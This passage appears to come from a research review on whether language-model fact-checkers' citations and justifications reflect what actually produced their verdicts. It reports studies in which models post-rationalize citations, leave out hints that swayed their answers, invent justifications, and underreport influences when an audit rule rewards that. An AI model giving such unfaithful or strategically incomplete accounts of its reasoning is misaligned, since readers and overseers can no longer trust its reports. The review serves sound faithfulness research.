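The zero in the first row follows from the design. The experimenters chose a passage that the original answer had not cited for that sentence. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the original answer again. The raw and attributable rates are therefore the same in this variant.

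The 100 percent in the third row also follows from the design, because the experimenters chose a passage that the original answer already cited somewhere. The raw rate of 84 percent therefore shows only that most of these passages kept a citation they already had, not that post-rationalization is rampant. Only the control for passages from a different question had to be measured. Without planted words, the models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2 percent, across all models and datasets.

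On the other three datasets, the attributable rate for retrieved but uncited passages was 9.1 percent for QAMPARI, 14.8 percent for HAGRID and 2.9 percent for RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but QAMPARI also uses Wikipedia and its rate is about one in eleven. RAGTruth uses web pages and has longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these differences lowers the rate.

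Some of the 14.0 percent on NQ may result from any change to the prompt, whichever words are added. If the experimenters pick only passages that were not cited for a sentence, random changes in the model's behaviour can only raise the rate. The third row of the table suggests that such changes are common, since about 16 percent of the passages lost their citation even though the experimenters had only added words to them. Adding four unrelated words to the same passage would show how much of the effect depends on which words are added.

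This problem affects the results for passages from a different question less, because both runs contain the unfamiliar passage and only the planted words differ. The rates for these passages were 10.8 percent on NQ, 4.4 percent on QAMPARI, 7.6 percent on HAGRID and 2.1 percent on RAGTruth. So the planted words do lead to citations, but probably somewhat less often than the headline figures suggest.

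### Why the two studies' rates differ

Both studies used NQ and planted words in relevant but uncited passages, yet one found 57 percent and the other 14. Several differences could contribute:

- **Number of citations allowed.** Command R+ could add the altered document to its existing citations. Qwen had to give up its original citation to cite the altered passage. This may well be the most important difference.
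- **Filtering on repeated words.** Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The latter found that the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even with nothing planted, so their reappearance says little about the plant. Dropping the filter would lower 57 percent to 39 at most, which leaves most of the gap.
- **The model and how it cites.** Command R+ is much larger and its makers trained it to cite. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it will cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes a version with them.
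- **The planted words.** Command R+ marks the exact phrase that each citation covers, so the experimenters could plant a complete name such as "Carl Weathers". Qwen doesn't mark phrases, and the rule based on word length can select a fragment.

The missing control probably explains very little. The original answer didn't cite Wallat and colleagues' relevant documents either, so their control would also be close to zero.

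Command R+ adds its citations after the answer by design. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes an "accurate" mode in which the model completes its response before adding any citations, and Cohere makes a similar procedure the default for the smaller Command R. A citation added afterward can still be faithful, provided the source influenced the text, as when a person writes a paragraph from a source and adds the footnote later.

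### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to search, read and answer over several steps. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search. The table gives attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages, so lower is better.

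| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the original model. The only significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it was not significant in two further checks that used other ways of planting or counting.

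The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. On NQ, a 7-point drop would halve the original rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. On RAGTruth, the original rate is too low to fall by that much.

The lack of improvement is still to be expected, because the reward does not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is correct. Training a verifier only to give correct verdicts probably won't improve its citations either.

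The agents also received five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches. The original model declined to answer 30 percent of the NQ questions and Search-R1 declined 42 percent, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by another method.

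### What a moved citation shows

The altered passage now contains planted words from the answer, and Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to use only the passages. Citing the altered passage could therefore be following that instruction rather than post-rationalization. For example, the cartoon summary is about the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a reader could reasonably take as naming the actor. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection but did not check by hand how many of their cases it applies to.

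The objection is much weaker for unrelated documents. Adding "Carl Weathers" to a text about Nixon doesn't make it say who played Apollo Creed.

Wallat and colleagues tried to check this by taking the cases where Command R+ had cited an altered document and giving the model only that document. It produced the original phrase in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 41 percent when it had all the documents it had originally cited, by their published counts. They conclude that most altered documents do not contain enough information for the answer. That is probably right, but the model still produced the phrase between a third and a half as often with the altered documents as with the genuine ones, and some of those answers may have come from memory.

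Even a clear case of word matching shows only how the model picked its citation. In the Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in passage 1 and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. Its citation of the cartoon would be unfaithful, but its answer would not have come from parametric knowledge. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully finds a supporting passage would never cite the cartoon.

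van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that answers it or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt citing, although the question was identical in both runs. The activity at the answer itself was not among the most decisive influences.

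This fits the idea that models cite by matching names, and that citing can run in parallel with answering. But the irrelevant documents were apparently about other subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the model matched a name or recognised a relevant document. Including a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would help distinguish the two. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that citing and answering are separate processes.

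### Changing the answer in the passages

One test avoids the problem with planted words by removing the model's answer from the evidence. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. As in the test with altered tables, a model that repeats the original value must have taken it from memory.

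In the main experiment, 8.2 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the original value. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 15.7 percent.

These rates depend heavily on how plausible the false value is. The rate for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model was 4.6 percent when the experimenters moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The smaller changes are the better guide to ordinary use, because a model may reject an absurd date no matter what it relied on before.

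An early version of the test also left the original values in the passages' titles, where the model could still read them. Fixing this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

Both studies tested this model on QAMPARI. Its citations followed planted words in 9.1 percent of cases, but it kept the original value in only 2.4 percent (3 of 124). The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the second figure covers only numeric answers, but it suggests that many citations move even when the answer came from the passages.

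The four larger models still gave a citation for 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for their answers from the passages. Citing a passage for an answer from memory is closer to post-rationalization than a moved citation is, but some of these citations may be legitimate. In one case, the experimenters changed the year to 1952 in three passages, and the model cited all three when it wrote that Jerry Reed played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* (1977). The year came from memory, but the passages may well have supported the actor's name, which the question asked for.

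Abbas and colleagues also found that natural language inference models could not pick out the answers that came from memory. They attribute this to the fact that such checks cannot detect post-rationalization, which is a real limit with ordinary answers. But in this experiment, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them contained the value it gave. A good checker should have rejected those citations, so the result also shows how easily small checkers overlook a wrong number.

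### From answers to verdicts

The planting test works for a justification's sentences about the evidence. In the Facebook example, an experimenter could copy "how often users share a photograph" from the justification into passage 11, which is about the Better Business Bureau. If the model then cites passage 11 instead of passage 9, it is probably matching words.

The verdict is harder to test this way. The word "Refuted" is not distinctive enough to plant in a passage, and planting a phrase from the justification may change what the passage implies about the claim.

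The closest experiment on verdicts comes from law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models whether the facts of a case violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked the same about Article 3. The verdict changed in 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model, although the models nearly always named the article they were asked about. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a fault, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither.

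The control used by Sadhu and colleagues is also useful for planting tests. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, 14 to 23 percent of the verdicts changed.

Fact-checking models sometimes reach the same verdict without relevant evidence. In the swapped-evidence experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, 33 of the 9-billion-parameter model's 43 definite verdicts matched its verdicts with the proper evidence, as did 17 of the 27-billion-parameter model's 21. The models may have reached these verdicts before using the evidence and added citations afterwards, but this test, like FAE, can't confirm that.

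A planting test could reveal more if the verifier also assessed each passage separately. Pavlíček and colleagues' system already does this, returning a verdict, the passages it cites, and a judgment of whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. An experimenter could compare all three before and after planting.

| Verdict | Assessment of the altered passage | Citation | Likely explanation |
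|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Moves to the altered passage | The model matched words. |
| Same | Now counts as evidence for the verdict | Moves to the altered passage | The model may have read the planted words as evidence. |
| Different | Any | Any | The edit affected the verdict, so the citations are no longer comparable. |

The model also writes the assessments, so it may adjust them to fit a verdict it has already reached. Repeating the comparison with unrelated words of the same length would show how much of any change comes from the edit alone.

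## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

Removing or altering evidence passages tests what they contribute to a verdict. An experimenter can also alter the model's written reasoning, for example by adding a mistake, and check whether the verdict changes. What this test can show depends on whether the model writes its justification before or after its verdict.

### Three orders of verdict and justification

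Most language models write from left to right, so each word can depend only on the words before it. There are three common designs:

- *Verdict first.* The model writes "refuted" and then justifies it. The justification comes too late to influence the verdict, though it can still correctly report what did. Pavlíček and colleagues describe replies that list the verdict first and the justification last, which would have this effect if the model writes them in that order.
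- *Reasoning first.* The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then gives a verdict.
- *Verdict supplied.* A person or another system picks the verdict, and the model writes a justification for it, as in Xing and colleagues' citation-recovery study.

A model that receives a verdict as an input can only rationalize it, because the model has no access to the reasons behind it. It would probably have justified the opposite verdict if prompted to. Researchers use this design to produce reasoning that they know is after the fact. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives the model the correct answer and prompts it for convincing steps that lead there.

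Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, but the order doesn't guarantee that it does. The model may settle on "refuted" internally as soon as it reads the claim. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

Many recent verifiers run on reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before they reply. If the reply opens with the verdict, the justification readers see still comes after the verdict and may differ from the thinking.

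### Corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four ways to alter a model's written reasoning. They cut it short and asked for an answer immediately, added a mistake to one sentence and let the model continue from there, paraphrased the beginning, or replaced all of it with dots.

In one multiple-choice maths question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent and chose the option 4.67 percent, so its answer depended on the written steps.

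The table shows results for a 175-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of scores give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the experimenters cut or altered the reasoning.

| Task | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
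| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without it. Larger models also tended to rely less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks tested, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model.

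A verifier may show the same pattern. If one passage plainly refutes a claim, the written reasoning may not affect the verdict. But checking a claim about a statistic may require a calculation that the model can't do without writing it down. Developers should test easy and hard claims separately.

The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy either, which suggests that its exact wording didn't carry useful hidden information.

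An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose an experimenter adds "Passage 9 says that Facebook pays for shares" to a verifier's reasoning about the Facebook hoax. A verifier that rereads passage 9 and still answers "refuted" is behaving well, but its unchanged answer counts against it in the test. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) similarly object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the test can't separate faithfulness to the reasoning from faithfulness to the question.

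*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already had a strong belief, but that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their belief was weak. Getting the same answer without the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

Some tests reward models for accepting whatever text they are given. One test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives the edited text to the model in a new session. The explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the new answer, so a model that always accepts the text would get a perfect score.

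*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting reasoning short, which tests whether the model needs it, and adding an error, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model can reach the right verdict without reasoning and still follow a bad argument when its written reasoning contains one.

### A verifier that settles its verdict early

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier found this combination in a fact-checking experiment with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA starts with a row of hidden tokens and reveals them one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident rather than working from left to right. Each prediction can use all the tokens revealed so far, including ones that come later in the text. An experimenter can therefore fix the verdict and let the model fill in the justification, or do the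 reverse.

LLaDA labeled AVeriTeC claims "supported" or "refuted" using evidence that people had collected. Its accuracy was 86.2 percent when the prompt asked for the verdict first and 89.0 percent when the prompt asked for the justification first. But under both prompts, the model settled its verdict within the first few steps and then filled in the justification around it.

Devasier prevented the model from revealing its verdict until it had written a certain share of the text, so that the justification would really come first.

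| Text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter did no harm because it was mostly formatting. After that, the model often favoured the correct verdict at first but abandoned it as the justification grew. The final accuracy is even worse than it looks, because a verifier that always answered "refuted" would have done almost as well. Devasier's separate results for supported and refuted claims imply that about 71 percent were refuted.

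Two further experiments tested whether the verdict influences the justification and whether the justification influences the verdict. In the first, Devasier imposed a wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted the imposed verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56 percent, it supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37 percent), invented facts (13 percent) or some other failure (6 percent). For example, one true claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The model wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation was on 26 September, although the evidence contained no dates.

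In the second experiment, Devasier masked words such as "true" and "refuted" in these corrupted justifications and had LLaDA predict only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 97.1 percent when it was given AVeriTeC's human-written justifications.

Together, these results show how a justification can influence a verdict that the model settled on before writing it. LLaDA's early verdict is only a preference until the model reveals it. That preference shapes the justification, but each new word becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a mistake in the justification can overturn the preference.

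An ordinary reasoning model might do the same, because it also predicts its verdict from everything it has written. If altering the reasoning in a corruption test changes the verdict, this shows only that the text *can* affect the verdict. The original reasoning may still have rationalized a verdict the model favored early on.

The 57.3 percent figure probably overstates how closely LLaDA followed the corrupted text. LLaDA was right on 73.4 percent of refuted claims but only 17.2 percent of supported ones, so it answered "refuted" most of the time for both kinds of claim. Devasier suggests that the model defaults to assuming that fact-checked claims are usually false. Masking may also have removed more of the useful words from supporting justifications than from refuting ones, since words like "hoax" remained visible. Repeating the test with an unrelated justification would show how much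 of the drop came from the mistakes themselves.

The study has other important limits:

- It tested one small diffusion model, while most verifiers write from left to right.
- It allowed only two labels, so the model could never answer "not enough information".
- All results come from single runs. LLaDA gives the same output each time, but a differently worded prompt might change the results.
- An LLM judge sorted the justifications into types of error, using categories that Devasier drew up after reading about 50 of them.
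- Justifications had room for only about 48 tokens, which leaves little space for careful reasoning.

Devasier also ran two left-to-right models. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly when it wrote the justification first, from 69.7 to 72.5 percent. Qwen3-8B fell from 89.5 to 88.0 percent, but its thinking mode was on, so it could reason before its verdict in both conditions.

### Adding a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a different test in 2023. They added a feature to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one version, in which the researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned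 the pattern.

People may well give a verifier hints without meaning to, for example by writing "I think this is fake, can you check?" If that comment changes the verdict, a justification that discusses only the passages omits a cause of the verdict.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Written reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude to get correct answers on harder problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

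Anthropic's researchers caution that their questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. Harder tasks might force a model to write down what it uses to reach its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test.

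Much of the difference between studies may come from what they count as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to assess the same 10,276 reasoning texts, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer.

| Model | Keyword patterns | Patterns, then three LLM judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
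| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the second method and seventh by the third. The keyword patterns accept any explicit reference to the hint, while the Claude judge checked whether the text treats the hint as a *reason* for the answer. The judge's test is stricter and closer to process faithfulness. For example, a verifier that writes "the user thinks this is fake, but I will check the passages" mentions the hint but denies its influence.

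These figures describe the models' thinking, which readers of a fact-check may never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the thinking with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested.

| Where hint-related keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
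| Neither | 11.8% |

The 55.4 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often justifications omit an influence, because many of the visible answers were a single letter with no explanation. But some answers contained an invented explanation. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking included a reason to favour option B. The model then chose the hinted option D and justified it with a mechanism involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its thinking. A published justification could be wrong in the same way, so developers should save the thinking and compare it with the justification.

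Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases that the hint test had classified as unfaithful and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered. For instance, a user's comment might lead a verifier to look harder for contradictions, and a contradiction it finds could then determine the verdict. A justification that cited the contradiction but not the comment would be incomplete, but it would still give a real reason for the verdict.

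### Changing a word in the claim

A hint is usually irrelevant to the correct answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted words into the text the model had to assess. If the inserted words change the prediction, the explanation should mention them.

One of their examples closely resembles fact-checking. The model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to decide whether this supports or contradicts "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the experimenters change the statement to "a tall person in a *blue* suit", the model switches to "contradiction". It gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

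One study tested small T5 models on three datasets by inserting text into examples and checking whether the explanation mentioned insertions that changed the prediction. For the worst model on each dataset, 37 to 59 percent of examples had at least one such insertion that the explanation left out. The study tried many insertions per example to find failures, so these figures don't show what share of ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

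Some of the models were given a label before they wrote an explanation, while others were not. Neither kind of model was consistently more faithful in the results. One design had the model write an explanation for every possible label, then chose the label most probable given its explanation. Each explanation was a rationalization, but it could still affect which label was chosen.

The word test needs adapting for fact-checking, where justifications often repeat the claim. An inserted word may therefore appear in a justification that never gives it as a reason. Suppose an experimenter changes "The Better Business Bureau put out a statement" to "The Better Business Bureau put out a *second* statement", and the verdict changes from "supported" to "not enough information". The justification should say that no passage mentions an earlier statement. Searching for the word "second" can't show whether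 it does, but *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses simple word matching.

Another option is to ask the model for numbers. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model rates how much each part of its input influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. The experimenters then replace a part several times and record how often the answer changes. If *p*ⱼ is the model's rating for part *j* and *D*ⱼ is the share of replacements that changed the answer, the score is

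−Σ (*p*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ)²

so a perfect report scores 0. For example, if a verifier rates passage 9 at 0.9 but replacing it changes the verdict only half the time, that passage costs 0.16 points.

Zhang and colleagues show that checking mainly the passages a model rated highly, to reduce the number of checks, rewards the model for underreporting, because passages with low ratings mostly go unchecked. When they explained the rewards to five commercial models, the models switched between honest reporting and underreporting almost exactly as the theory predicts. An ordinary verifier has no such incentive, but training it on this score could create one. Testers should therefore also check some passages regardless of their ratings.

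### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they show only whether the outputs are consistent. A model's verdict and explanation could agree even if the model produced them in different ways. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

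They ran eight existing tests on 11 open models. The table shows the share of explanations that six of the tests classed as faithful on e-SNLI, the dataset that contains the black suit example.

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the input | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Add a hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
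| Add a mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, mostly gave the same answer despite the changes. It therefore scored 100 percent on tests where the answer should stay the same and 0 percent on those where it should change, so neither score is much evidence about its explanations.

Because the tests disagree, nobody should report the result of a single test as a verifier's "faithfulness". The tests still have some value, and different results are to be expected because Lanham and colleagues designed each of theirs to rule out one kind of failure. They also acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

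One reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is that failing a test can be more informative than passing it. If a hint changes the verdict and the justification gives only other reasons, the justification has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not detect the hint, so we shouldn't expect its justification to mention it. That objection is fair, but the reader still gets an incomplete account. The reply is weaker for tests that corrupt the reasoning, because a model may "fail" by sensibly ignoring a mistake.

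Faithfulness can also be defined by behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say that their measure captures sensitivity to particular replacements, not the model's internal representations. A reader of a fact-check may only need to know that the verdict would change if the content of passage 9 were different. But a model may respond properly to one kind of change and not to others.

The most direct test is to look inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank moved toward this with CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, so it is 1 if the words contribute to both in the same proportions. They still call this a measure of self-consistency, because it doesn't examine the model's parameters.

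Other researchers do change the model's parameters, making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on this unlearning test. The models' scores on behavioural tests like those in the table also improved in 47 of 55 comparisons, which suggests that these tests measure more than surface agreement. But training on one test that corrupts the reasoning improved scores on another such test in only two-thirds of comparisons, so the tests are not interchangeable.

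Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal activity at each step into words and train a classifier on these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. Training such a classifier requires examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* creates such examples by giving the model the answer, or by keeping only cases where a hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The cause of the answer is largely known in these cases, but a detector trained on them could still miss a verifier that rationalizes without a hint.

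## Building systems whose justifications follow their evidence

The simplest remedy revises the verifier's text without changing the verifier. A deeper change uses ordinary program code to filter verdicts and citations, and the deepest retrains the model. Most of these methods improve only evidence support, though researchers tend to describe all of them as improving "faithfulness".

### Revising a draft by debate

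Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, had several copies of GPT-3.5 argue about the faults in a draft before another copy rewrote it:

1. The model writes an explanation from the claim and the evidence.
2. Two "debaters" each list its errors. One works from a list of nine error types and the other doesn't.
3. Each debater reads the other's list and corrects its own.
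4. A judge model decides whether the two lists agree. If they don't, step 3 repeats, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. A "refiner" rewrites the explanation using both lists.

Six of the nine error types cover names, events and descriptions, each of which can be misreported or invented. In one example, the evidence credits a list of jokes to a blogger called Fritz Edmunds, not to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. A justification that credited "Fritz Foxworthy" would contain a misreported name, and one that credited "Elon Musk" would contain an invented name. The other three types are incoherent reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence.

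Annotators then examined explanations of 20 PolitiHop claims.

| Method | Judged faithful | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 20% | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 5% | 42 |
| One model criticises and revises its own draft | 20% | 32 |
| Debate, then revision | 30% | 17 |

"Faithful" here means consistent with the evidence. Debate produced six faithful explanations and a single prompt produced four, a difference that could easily be chance, though the fall in errors is more encouraging. The first row seems to be the source of the estimate that 80 percent of explanations contain hallucinated details. That estimate rests on 16 of 20 explanations, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent. Some of the 16 may have contained nothing invented, because citing an irrelevant fact also counted as an error.

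The automatic scores did not reflect these problems. GPT-4 Turbo, grading with G-Eval, gave every method an average between 4.70 and 4.99 out of 5. Its best correlation with the annotators was 0.15, when it graded sentence by sentence using the list of error types.

Later systems mostly use debate to reach the verdict itself. In *Debating Truth* (2025), two models argue opposite sides and a moderator decides. Without training, the moderator tended to choose neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. *Tool-MAD* (2026) scores how well the answers agree with the retrieved documents, continues the debate until the scores are high enough, and shows them to the judge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reviews research that attributes most of the gain from debate to a simple majority vote over the models' first answers. *Beyond Detection* (2025) reports that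 explanations from debating models persuaded people about as well as experts' explanations when the verdict was right, but could reinforce misconceptions when it was wrong.

Revision can even reduce process faithfulness. In the Facebook example, a reviser would correct the false sentence about a 2015 announcement, and readers of the published text could no longer see the mistake that produced the verdict. Developers should keep the first draft and ask for a new verdict whenever the revision changes a fact that the verdict relied on.

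### Letting code block verdicts

A program can block the publication of text that fails a check. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) adds such a check after a debate between models. If the summary's entailment score is below 0.95, the models get a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those fail, the system publishes a report of the disagreement instead.

The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested applies its rules to the verdict, using the model's own assessment of each passage. The program changes the verdict to "not enough information" in any of these cases:

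- No passage has the matching stance with a confidence of at least 0.6.
- The verdict is "supported", but the model reports that the evidence doesn't cover the whole claim.
- Passages point both ways and the verdict isn't "conflicting evidence", or the verdict is "conflicting evidence" and they don't.
- The claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", and a second call to the model finds that the passages don't establish who said what and when.

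| Setting | Verdicts blocked | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts that became correct abstentions | No effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 claims, small stores of annotated evidence | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| The same claims, full Wikipedia and web collections | 37 | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| Ten models on identical evidence, without the reporting-word rule | 114 | 57 | 22 | 35 |

In the first setting, the nine verdicts in the last column were also wrong, so the rules blocked 14 wrong verdicts and 10 right ones. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from 220 to 215, because replacing a wrong verdict with an unnecessary abstention still counts as an error, though a reader is better off without the wrong verdict. Blocking verdicts at random would have done much worse, since about three-quarters of the model's verdicts were right.

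Most of the damage came from the rule about reporting words, which blocked seven right verdicts and three wrong ones. For example, it checked the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Without that rule, the others would have blocked 11 wrong verdicts and three right ones. But the effect of the rules varied across the ten models, from four correct verdicts gained to fifteen lost, depending largely on how reliably each model filled in the fields that the rules inspect.

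A system can easily correct some blocked verdicts instead of abstaining. In 27 cases across the ten models, the verdict contradicted the model's own assessment of every passage it was confident about. Taking the verdict from those assessments would have given the right answer in 19 of the 27 cases.

### Letting code reach the verdict

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by the same research group, describes a procedure that does take the verdict from the assessments:

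1. Two model roles propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. Code checks that the quotation occurs in the cited passage.
3. An auditor model reads the quotation without knowing what the proposer thought it showed.
4. Code enters the finding in a ledger if the auditor reads it the same way and no further rule blocks it.
5. Code derives the verdict. It is "refuted" if the ledger contains findings against the claim and none for it, and "supported" in the reverse case. If the ledger is empty, the procedure abstains.
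6. A model writes an explanation of the result.

With a 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the procedure reached a verdict on 166 of 300 AVeriTeC claims and was right on 130 of them (78 percent). It abstained on 132 claims, and a single call to the same model was right on 63 of these. The published counts imply that at least 22 of those 63 answers were "not enough information", so the abstentions lost at most 41 correct definite verdicts.

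The researchers also replaced the single model's verdicts with the procedure's, except where the procedure abstained. This corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones, raising the number correct from 186 to 195. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the single model gave 196 correct at a similar cost, so the main reason to build a ledger is the record it leaves.

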